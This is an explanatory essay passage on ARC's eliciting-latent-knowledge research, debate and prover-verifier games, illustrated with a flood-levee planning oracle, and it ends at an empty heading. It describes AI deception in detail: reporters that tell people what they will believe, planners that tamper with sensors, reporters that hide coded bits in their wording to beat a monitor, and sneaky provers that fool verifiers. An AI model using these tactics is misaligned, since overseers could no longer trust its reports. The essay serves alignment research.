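Suppose the developers collect 10,000 questions, and people answer every one correctly. The direct translator reports what happened and the human simulator reports what people think happened, so on these questions they give the same correct answers. Both therefore have a training loss of zero, and the labels give no reason to prefer either one. Astral Codex Ten compares the outcome to a coin toss. In practice, the outcome would depend on the training method's tendencies, such as a bias towards simpler solutions. Developers can try to shift these tendencies with a regulariser,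 a penalty that favours one kind of solution among those that fit the data equally well.

Now suppose that 20 of the 10,000 videos show a thief swapping the diamond for a glass copy so skilfully that the labellers don't notice. They answer "yes, the diamond is still there". If each answer that differs from the label costs one point, the losses are:

| Reporter | All 10,000 labels correct | 20 labels wrong in a predictable way |
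|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 20 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 |

The labels are 99.8% accurate, but they now favour the human simulator. The direct translator's 20 extra errors are all honest answers, which training will push the reporter away from giving. Collecting more data of the same quality makes this worse. With a million labels, the direct translator loses 2,000 points and the human simulator still loses none.

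The human simulator gains this advantage only from mistakes it can predict. If labellers occasionally hit the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict when, and both lose the same amount on average. But people who watch the same kind of misleading video tend to make the same mistake. Predictable wording can also give the simulator an advantage, because an honest answer in different words looks like a mistake. According to the discussion under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a question usually has many correct answers, and a reporter that must match the one a person would write needs a good understanding of how that person thinks.

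### What happens when a planner searches for safe plans

A human simulator can be harmful in planning even if people are rarely wrong, because a search program looks for the plans that get the best answers, and these include the plans that fool people. A numerical example from Christiano and colleagues shows how large the effect can be.

A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over a typical set of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. So the diamond appears safe about 2% of the time, and a person who sees it there thinks the two explanations are equally likely. But some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera. These plans have a 49% chance of tampering. A person can see these memory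 accesses but doesn't know why they matter, so they still think the two explanations are equally likely.

| | Typical plans | Plans that access the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diamond appears safe | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that it is safe, according to the direct translator | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that it is safe, according to the human simulator | 1% | 25% |

For typical plans, both reporters give the same correct answer on average. A developer who tested the human simulator only on those plans could conclude that it was well calibrated. But a search for the plan with the highest reported chance of safety will find one that accesses the memory. The human simulator rates that plan 25 times as safe as a typical one, although the plan is no safer and is far more likely to deceive the owner.

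In the flood example, the search would find the plan that blocks the gauge, and the reporter would answer that the fields stay dry. Its explanation would match the predicted readings and everything the council knows about levees. This could leave the council worse off than having no reporter, since it might otherwise have sent someone to look at the fields.

### The same problem in the earlier objectives

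This weakness is plainest when the objective is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model that predicts people's ratings is designed to simulate human judgement. If a rater would approve of an explanation that hides the flooded farmland, an accurate model of the rater will give that explanation a high score too.

An objective that rewards good decisions fails in the same way if the council later judges its vote by the blocked gauge, because the system then earns its reward even though the vote flooded the farms.

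Rewarding accurate beliefs can still favor a false explanation if the world is measured incorrectly. The score compares the user's belief *b* with the world *w*. Band and colleagues could use such a score because their trivia questions came with answers, but for a levee, *w* has to come from a person or an instrument. Suppose an honest explanation convinces the council that the fields have a 90% chance of flooding. They flood, but the blocked gauge records them as dry. The council gave "dry" a probability of 10%, so the logarithmic score is −3.3 bits. A false explanation that made the council certain the fields would stay dry would get a perfect score of 0. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle has the same weakness, because hiding an answer from its readers doesn't correct a faulty measurement.

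Bengio and colleagues' design tries to address this, because it would record a labeller's answer as a claim, not a fact. In principle, that separates "the fields are dry" from "the council believes the fields are dry". But the design still lacks an algorithm for telling facts from claims, so the human simulator remains a reasonable test of it.

Training a reporter to reveal the model's own knowledge therefore still depends on human judgement. The baseline reporter is supposed to reveal *q*, but its training labels come from people who cannot see *q*. With this target, however, a correct answer exists inside the system, and a better training method might find it.

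### Is the main obstacle bad labels?

Yudkowsky's account focuses on labelling mistakes. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. User1 places objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever they see a strawberry there. The developers hope the AI will learn what a strawberry is from the button presses.

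The button press is the last step in a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 puts it on the pedestal, User2 sees it, User2 decides that it is a strawberry, and User2 presses the button. The AI could learn a concept from any point in this chain, and a later point usually predicts the labels better because it includes the effects of everything before it. If User2 slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, a model of User2 and the control room can explain the label, but no fact about strawberries can. Arbital concludes that for a sufficiently advanced AI, the best classifier of the labels will "always pass through User2".

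The AI cannot find out by experiment whether a plastic strawberry counts, because User2 will press the button if the fake is convincing. Adding a third person to overrule User2 doesn't solve this, since the AI can learn to fool that person too. The problem may also stay hidden during development. A system that understands fruit better than it understands people might learn the right concept at first, and switch to modelling User2 only after it becomes more capable.

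Christiano and colleagues agree that the human simulator can copy any systematic mistake, but they think the more basic question is which reporter training prefers when there are no mistakes. They argue that perfect labels would not be enough, because the two reporters would still tie. They also think that developers have several promising ways to deal with mistakes:

- The loss could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. This stops harmless differences in wording from counting as errors.
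- Another AI could point out ways in which a label might be wrong, and people could decline to label cases where they were no longer sure.
- Developers could look for the few labels with the most influence on the reporter, then check them again or throw them out.

To collect a billion labels without expecting more than about one mistake, people would need an error rate of one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this may be achievable with enough care. An error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be enough if the reporter needed only 10,000 labels, but they expect the hardest cases to need a lot of data because the honest reporter may be complicated.

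Both obstacles can be measured in wrong answers. Suppose training has a built-in bias toward the direct translator equal to 50 wrong answers. Training then produces the direct translator despite the 20 mistakes in the earlier example. If the bias equals only 5 wrong answers, training produces the human simulator, and developers could fix this by finding 16 of the mistakes. If training is biased toward the human simulator to begin with, even perfect labels won't help.

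This seems a good reason to study the preference first, since nobody can say how accurate the labels need to be without knowing it. But the optimism about reaching that accuracy rests on argument alone, without measurements of how often careful labellers are wrong. The most damaging labels are the ones people get wrong with confidence, and asking labellers to skip cases they feel unsure about won't remove them. The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Arbital says that keeping the strawberry concept separate from User2 "doesn't seem impossible" for machine learning, and suggests forms of regularisation that might do it. The main doubt it raises is whether such a fix would last as the system became more capable.

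### What it means for a model to know something

The approach assumes that the predictor knows things it doesn't report. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. Instead, they describe what would make a convincing example of a model that answers wrongly despite knowing the right answer. The question must be about something real, with effects that people roughly understand. The model must understand how people use the words, and its answer must be clearly wrong. Some feature of the model's calculations must also reliably track the thing the question is about, and that feature must improve the model's predictions.

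The blocked gauge can meet these conditions. Suppose some part of the predictor becomes active whenever silt covers the inlet, and without that part the predictor would wrongly forecast high readings. The predictor then has latent knowledge of the silt, and a reporter that answers that the gauge is working has failed. If the predictor has instead learned only that readings are low every August, it may forecast them correctly without representing the silt or the fields. A reporter that then answers that the fields are dry is wrong, but its answer doesn't contradict any latent knowledge.

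These conditions are evidence of knowledge, but Christiano and colleagues do not claim that all knowledge meets them. Human judgement settles disputed cases. Christiano and colleagues consider this acceptable for now because the training methods they examined fail in cases where it is hard to doubt that the model has the knowledge.

### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation. They want correct answers to questions that already make sense to people, in cases where anyone who knew what had happened would agree on the answer. The reporter doesn't need to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases.

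One of their examples is a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. A physicist's model might represent it as constantly changing fields, but the reporter should still say that it is the same chair. If someone secretly replaced it with a copy, the reporter should not say "nothing has happened to it", because that is clearly wrong. If someone replaced it piece by piece, people might argue about whether it is still the same chair, but they would agree that something had happened to it.

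Narrow questions would help a lot with a planning oracle. The council could ask whether the gauge will show the true water level, or whether anyone outside the town will lose property. The council could ask the second question without suspecting that a levee can flood farms downstream, so a direct translator could reveal a harm the council had not thought of. But the translator would answer only what the council asked, so there would still be the problem of choosing what to include when nobody has asked.

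Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety in general. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to learn, people can later work out harder questions about what they want. This plan depends on nobody corrupting that learning, and they acknowledge that narrow elicitation cannot detect every way of corrupting it.

They give the example of a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The viewer never notices anything wrong. A reporter could truthfully say that the viewer is alive, well and thinking normally, because the mechanism that changed the viewer's values is beyond their understanding and they can't distinguish it from chance.

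An explanation could work the same way as the advertisement. Suppose a planner has a hundred accurate explanations of the levee and predicts that one will gradually make the council trust every plan the system proposes. If the planner's objective rewarded getting later plans accepted, it would have a reason to pick that explanation. A direct translator would answer questions about the river and the farms correctly, but under narrow elicitation it would not have to warn the council about the explanation's effect on their trust.

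Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such cases separately, by using the fact that harmful influence of this kind is rare unless someone selects for it. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference among many possible advertisements. In most futures where they watch a different one, they conclude that a world full of paperclips is a bad idea. An AI could give more weight to what those other versions of the viewer conclude, without having to understand how the manipulation works. It would have to predict what people would have thought in situations that never occurred, and Christiano and colleagues say much more work is needed to tell whether the idea is viable. The approach could also fail when the healthy case is the unusual one. For example, if most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, averaging over all of them would favour the conclusions of people who had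 gone mad.

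## Attempts to favour the honest reporter, and the counterexamples to them

Training on correct labels does not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. To favour the direct translator, developers could collect labels that the human simulator would get wrong, or add a regulariser that penalises the human simulator more heavily. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report on latent knowledge, has looked hard for ways to do both.

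### A builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper, in a game with two roles:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a world where it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder describes what an honest reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead.
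5. The builder can ask for more detail, and then argue that the world is inconsistent or that training would find the honest reporter after all. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

Christiano and colleagues judge each proposal by its worst case, however unlikely, because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The game also lets them examine many training methods in the time it would take to run one experiment, including how those methods would work on models that nobody can build yet.

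They also require a solution to use only slightly more computation than training the predictor without an honest reporter. Several proposals do not meet this requirement.

### Labels from people who know more

In the baseline strategy, the labels come from people who see only the video and the list of actions. Suppose instead that a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator builds a plan around one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't, so a reporter that copies the observer gets this question wrong.

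The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has detected the tampering. When the predictor hasn't detected it, the direct translator gets the question wrong too, so the two are tied again. Later, the tampering might rely on a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most thorough simulated observer would miss that, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

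People could try to learn such facts first, with help from AI assistants trained by methods such as debate and amplification. Christiano and colleagues think this could take too many resources, even if the assistants are honest and do good research. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The predictor could then contain information that people lack the resources to learn, and a reporter could simulate people who have learned everything their resources allow.

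Imitative generalisation tries to close this gap by searching for better human understanding in much the same way that training searches for a better predictor. A program considers possible changes Δ to a person's model of the world. It learns to forecast what the person would predict after adopting each change, then searches for the change that gives the best predictions. With a logarithmic score, the objective would be to choose the Δ that maximises

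Σ log *P*ₕ₊Δ(*v*₂ | *v*₁, *a*), summed over the recorded cases

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the first and second parts of the video, *a* is the vault's actions, and *P*ₕ₊Δ is the person's forecast after adopting the change. The person then uses the improved model to operate the vault and label what happened.

This objective rewards accurate predictions of the video and has no term for the diamond. The hope is that the best change would add facts about transistors and leave the person's idea of a diamond unchanged. But the model that predicts best may not include the concept of a diamond at all. This is an ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts do not match human ones.

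A councillor who adopted such a model of the river could forecast every gauge reading and still not know whether the fields were flooded. A score based on the accuracy of those forecasts would rate the councillor as perfectly informed. So to understand a plan, a user needs to predict what the instruments will show and also connect whatever produces those predictions to the things they care about.

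Christiano and colleagues compare the person's position to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Working out the universe's rules from scratch might take people tens of thousands of years. With the code, they might need only a few years to find the part that corresponds to ordinary objects, and it might be obvious when they had it right. But a training method needs a description of how to recognise the right correspondence in any model, and nobody has one. Without that description, searching for the correspondence is the same as searching for a reporter, and the search can find the human simulator.

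The usual illustration of a mismatch is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but think such a case is unlikely. They are much more worried about a predictor whose concepts are so messy that people wouldn't recognise them as concepts.

### Making the human simulator expensive

Since better labels did not break the tie, the next proposals examine how the reporter arrives at its answers. Training minimises

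errors on the labelled questions + *λ* × penalty

where *λ* sets the strength of the regulariser. If the two reporters make the same errors, training should choose whichever has the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, while the direct translator only needs to match each human concept to the predictor's representation of it. Developers could also train a separate reporter for each kind of question, so that each translator has to cover only a few concepts.

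However, the dictionary may need to grow with the predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the human simulator takes 10 million parameters. For a modest predictor, the dictionary might take 1 million, so the penalty would favour the dictionary. For a predictor that models everything as atoms, the entry for "a person in the room" could be enormous. If the dictionary then takes 100 million parameters, the same penalty will favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that translation from physics can't grow more complex forever, because the physical world is finite, but they find a long dictionary plausible given how hard existing networks are to interpret.

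A penalty on computation time seems to do better, because the human simulator has to work out how a person would see the whole situation to answer even one question. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning and look up the answer, and this advantage might increase as the predictor grows.

Penalizing computation time does little to favour the direct translator if simulating a person takes little computation on the training questions. Some problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are too hard for any reporter, including the direct translator. If the remaining questions need only modest reasoning, the human simulator's running time stays about the same however large the predictor becomes, and looking things up in a predictor with ten trillion variables could take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less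 discouraging than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out a set of questions hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage, and left the idea open for further work.

### Knowing the belief before the facts

Another penalty applies to reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. Suppose the predictor works through events roughly in the order they happen. The direct translator can answer a question about noon as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens at noon. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because a later clue might change what a person believes. In one example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips much later. A person who watches to the end realises the diamond is gone, so the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip.

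The penalty adds two amounts of computation:

penalty = the predictor's work to reach the values that the reporter reads + the reporter's own work

If this sum left out the reporter's own work, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the calculation itself.

The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that looks for an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or the person will believe it is. It answers "yes" as soon as it finds one. On the training questions, people's beliefs are correct, so this shortcut causes no errors. Searching for these arguments takes some computation, but it is worthwhile if each further step of the predictor takes a lot of computation.

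Suppose a careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may still need a lot of computation to determine whether the theft happens, but it can already determine that the person won't believe the diamond is gone. The reporter therefore stops at that point and answers that the diamond is safe.

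The same thing can happen with the levee. Suppose the plan lasts ten weeks, and the council asks whether the farmland will flood in week 6. In some cases, silt blocks the gauge in week 2 and nobody visits the fields, so the council will believe they are dry even if they flood.

| Reporter | Weeks it needs if the gauge works | Weeks it needs if silt blocks the gauge | Its answer if silt blocks the gauge and the fields flood |
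|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10 | 10 | dry |
| Direct translator | 6 | 6 | flooded |
| Shortcut reporter | 6 | 2 | dry |

If the training set contains some cases where the gauge was blocked but the fields stayed dry anyway, the shortcut gets them all right and skips four weeks of prediction on each, so training selects it over the direct translator. The penalty was based on the assumption that beliefs come after facts, since people learn from evidence that the facts produce. Successful tampering breaks that connection, which can make the belief easier to predict than the truth.

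### Checking the reporter against other predictors and other cases

Christiano and colleagues then considered a feature of dictionaries. A direct translator might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If a different predictor used those variables for something else, the answers would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way. This suggests a penalty of

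log(number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers)

A reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the expected predictor. If the real predictor matches the description, the reporter simulates a person, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score. Storing a description of a complicated predictor would take many parameters, so an added complexity penalty might rule this reporter out. But even an enormous predictor can have a short description. For example, a physics simulation can have a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

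The last regulariser in the report checks for inconsistencies across cases. Suppose two levee plans are almost identical, but in one a camera shows the silt blocking the gauge. A reporter that describes a blocked gauge in that case and a working gauge in the other looks suspicious. The human simulator considers each case separately, so this check might expose it.

A more elaborate reporter could work out which checks people will apply and give answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false but consistent story nearly always exists. The difficulty of finding one probably depends on how sophisticated people's checks are, not on the size of the predictor, so with a large enough predictor, honest reporting would again be harder than finding such a story. They say this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still favour direct translation.

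### The 2022 prize, and hidden codes

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample published so far, so a prize did not mean that ARC thought the proposal would work. ARC then described a new counterexample for each family of winners.

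Many entrants started from the fact that the direct translator's answers contain information that isn't in the video. A simple way to use this fact is to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. However, a reporter can earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

The most popular winning idea was to reward answers that are useful to another AI. In the usual version, a second model uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network as it runs. The reporter gets a higher reward when the guesses are better. An honest description of the situation should help a model with limited computing power, whereas random stories shouldn't help it much.

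The reporter can cheat by hiding a message in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in two equally natural ways, forty answers can carry forty bits, enough to pick out one of about a trillion messages. A human reader sees forty ordinary sentences that match what they would have believed. When people don't know the answer to a question, the reporter could also use its "yes" or "no" to encode part of the message.

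Entrants proposed removing the choice of wording, for example by allowing only a few fixed answers, and checking that the answers were consistent. This defeats the simple codes, but the reporter can still hide information in details that the observations don't settle, such as ARC's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could ban irrelevant questions like that, but relevant ones can have the same problem. If the gauge might be faulty, the readings don't determine how deep the water is in each field, and the reporter could make up a consistent set of depths that encodes the predictor's activations. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently, and treated it as an additional pessimistic assumption.

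Any method that rewards text for what another model can recover from it risks encouraging hidden codes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for describing a language model's activations in ordinary language without human labels. An autoencoder normally learns by compressing its input and then rebuilding it. If the compressed form is text, accurate rebuilding alone doesn't prove that the text means what it seems to mean.

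Some entrants suggested rewarding answers that are useful to a person, for example by helping them predict the rest of the video. This favours the human simulator. Suppose silt has blocked the gauge and the fields are flooded. A council that hears the truth has to work out what a blocked gauge will show. If it hears that the fields are dry, it will correctly expect low readings. The human simulator produces this false answer because it fits the readings, and the answer describes a world that works as the council expects.

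Another proposal was to penalise a reporter if its internal calculations would help someone predict people's behaviour. The human simulator contains a model of people, so it should incur the penalty. ARC replied that a reporter could contain the same model, scrambled so that nobody could use it for anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator.

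Other prizewinning ideas failed in worlds where the predictor has an awkward structure:

- **Continuity.** A robber raises a fake screen a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator then switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has barely changed. A penalty on sudden changes would catch this if similar worlds always had similar activations. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect on the meaning.
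- **Causal interventions.** Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later calculations, and ask people whether the other answers still make sense. A dishonest reporter could watch one particular spot in the predictor. If somebody changes it, the reporter reads the change as a coded instruction and simulates what a person would say about the altered situation.
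- **A series of reporters.** Developers start with a simple predictor, for which honesty may be the easiest policy, and update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. ARC links this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. But the predictor may develop a second, quite different way of predicting. Even if it relies on this only slightly at first, the reporter needs a whole new dictionary for it, and adding a human simulator for that part could be easier.

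### How much the counterexamples prove

None of these approaches worked in the worst case. Even so, the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues says that Christiano would give perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that changed the overall picture. They had expected the main obstacle to be finding any objective that favoured the direct translator. Several of their regularisers seemed to do this in the simplest cases, so they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty.

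Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of optimist who doubt that a worst-case solution is necessary. Some expect that models trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly, or that researchers will find some other method that works in practice. Others think developers can find a better method with the help of weaker AI systems, whose work people can break into pieces and check. Many machine-learning researchers also distrust theoretical work on AI safety because it gets too little feedback from reality. Christiano and colleagues share much of this concern, but argue that having to produce precise counterexamples provides enough feedback.

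The optimists have a reasonable point, because a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it would happen. Most of the counterexamples above assume that simulating a person is easier than translating the predictor's knowledge, and neither the report nor the prize results measure this in a real system. A planning oracle for rivers might use concepts close to a hydrologist's, in which case a simple complexity penalty could work. But a developer could not tell from good answers on easy questions whether this was such a case. Developers can at least learn from the counterexamples what they would need to measure, such as how much harder translation becomes as the predictor grows.

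On a related question, *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano counts them as having broken down if developers can no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. He thinks developers could push existing methods much further than they do, and counts this among the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. A commenter replied that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning, and doubted that any techniques are worth extending.

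### From honest reporters to explanations of networks

ARC has since moved towards explaining why a network behaves as it does. For ordinary plans, the predictor might forecast low gauge readings because the fields are dry. It forecasts the same readings for the plan that blocks the inlet, but for a different reason. Developers with a precise account of the usual reason could detect that it did not apply to this plan and warn the council, even if no reporter could translate what had happened.

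This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, discussed it in an interview with Filan (2023). ARC hoped to define an anomaly mathematically by first formalising the rough arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof. Applied to a planning oracle, the method would alert the council that something unusual lay behind the readings, but would not explain that the farms would flood.

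ARC also wanted to use its explanations to estimate the chance of rare disasters, as David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Random testing is a poor way to find such failures because they almost never occur in the tests. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tried several estimation methods on small language models with one to four layers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers having a second model judge whether each output is catastrophic, but points out that a smarter model could fool the judge. The judge would then have the same weakness as the people who label the vault's videos.

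Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he pointed out that some of what a network does has no deeper explanation. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is the name. An explanation has to accept such facts as given, but if it also accepts "the model behaves well when we ask it to", the deception it was supposed to reveal could stay hidden. He saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation should accept. He also objected that an AI guarding a vault might build another AI or hire people to help, and an explanation that relied on those helpers following their instructions could miss the means they used.

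In a 2026 reply, ARC says that its position has changed. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation, and to accept as given only facts about the outside data, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC presents this as a bolder claim that will be easier to disprove. It also accepts that explaining one AI doesn't guarantee that any AI built by that AI will be safe.

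*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's current work. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about estimating a network's average behaviour. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC instead wants to calculate the estimate from the network's parameters. It conjectures that for any architecture this can do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random parameters. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms, partly because the workings of a finished network could be obscured, much like those of the scrambled human simulator.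 The account says that many of these ideas are not fully worked out, and that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

Christiano puts the chance that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance that a solution to a different problem existed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. He is confident that every computation has a good explanation, but thinks it is less likely than not that finding the explanation is about as easy as finding the behaviour through training. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including him.

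Mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold. The researcher writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and can't explain how it would work. ARC has also spent little time recently on how to reward an AI for making the world good rather than for making the user think it is good. The researcher suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to do either, and expects it will be years before anyone can test ways of getting the first.

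## Rewarding explanations that survive an opponent's criticism

Even a perfect direct translator would mention the flooded farmland only if the council asked about it. Another approach is to reward a second AI system for finding what the first one's explanation omits or distorts. People often recognise a serious objection they would never have thought of, so a council that could not have listed the farmland as a risk may still see that it matters once the second system mentions it.

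### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a training game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each maximise its chance of winning.

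"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The systems follow this one line of argument until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind, so they never list everything relevant to the choice.

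A single line of argument can settle a large question. Suppose a proposer claims that 1,024 fields will all stay dry. The opponent says which half of them contains a field that will flood, then which half of that half, and after ten steps the council has to check only one field. Irving and colleagues use this kind of halving to count prime numbers. They prove that with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one system's answer can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

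The proof does not cover real people, and the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two systems competed to influence its answer by revealing pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The systems could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues say this condition is essential, since nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. In a planning oracle, the closest equivalent to a pixel is the predictor's recorded forecast. If the opponent can display the forecast for the farmland, and neither system can alter it, the proposer cannot credibly deny it.

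### When exposing the farmland wins

The accuracy score ranked a paragraph of ten routine answers above one about the farmland. In a debate, the proposer can still open with the bridge road and the footpath, but the opponent can then say that the levee will flood the farms. The council decides which system told it the most useful true thing, and picks the opponent. The council weighs the farmland after hearing about it, so nobody has to assign it a weight in advance. A proposer that expects this will disclose the harm itself or look for a plan that spares the farms. Debate also discourages misleading truths. If the proposer reports that the levee held in every simulated flood, the opponent can point out that all those floods were moderate.

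This reward encourages disclosure only if the council can tell real objections from invented ones. Suppose the opponent wins a share *r* of debates when it exposes a real omission, and a smaller share *f* when it invents a harm. A proposer that hides the farmland then wins 1 − *r* of its debates. A proposer that discloses it leaves the opponent with only invented harms, and wins 1 − *f*. If *r* is 80% and *f* is 30%, the proposer wins 20% of debates by hiding the farmland and 70% by disclosing it. If the council believes invented harms as readily as real ones, the proposer gains nothing by disclosing.

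The opponent also has to know about the farmland and have a reason to mention it. In a debate between two levee designs that would both flood the farms, neither side gains by mentioning the flooding. An opponent whose only job is to find fault with the proposed plan does gain, so for planning oracles a critic seems safer than a rival with its own plan.

### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

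An adversary can also improve explanations during training without ever addressing the user. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from provers in earlier rounds.
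2. The prover received either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role at random. The helpful role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

The sneaky solutions then became training examples for the next verifier, so each round made the checker harder to fool.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate at checking them. When training included the verifier, the contractors' accuracy and speed on helpful solutions improved from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to check.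 It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggest developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to write the justification.

The verifier's robustness depended on its size. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and newly trained sneaky provers could still fool it until the fourth round. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack the researchers tried after the initial round, each lasting up to 8,000 training steps. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

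The method needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant improvement in human checking, though this study too had design flaws. For a levee, nobody knows the right answer in advance. An explanation that omits the farmland can also reach the correct answer about the town, so training would treat it as a success. Developers could use old plans whose side effects are already known, and train the sneaky prover to hide those effects. It is uncertain whether a checker trained this way would notice an unfamiliar side effect, and Kirchner and colleagues tested their method only on grade-school maths.

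### How well judges do

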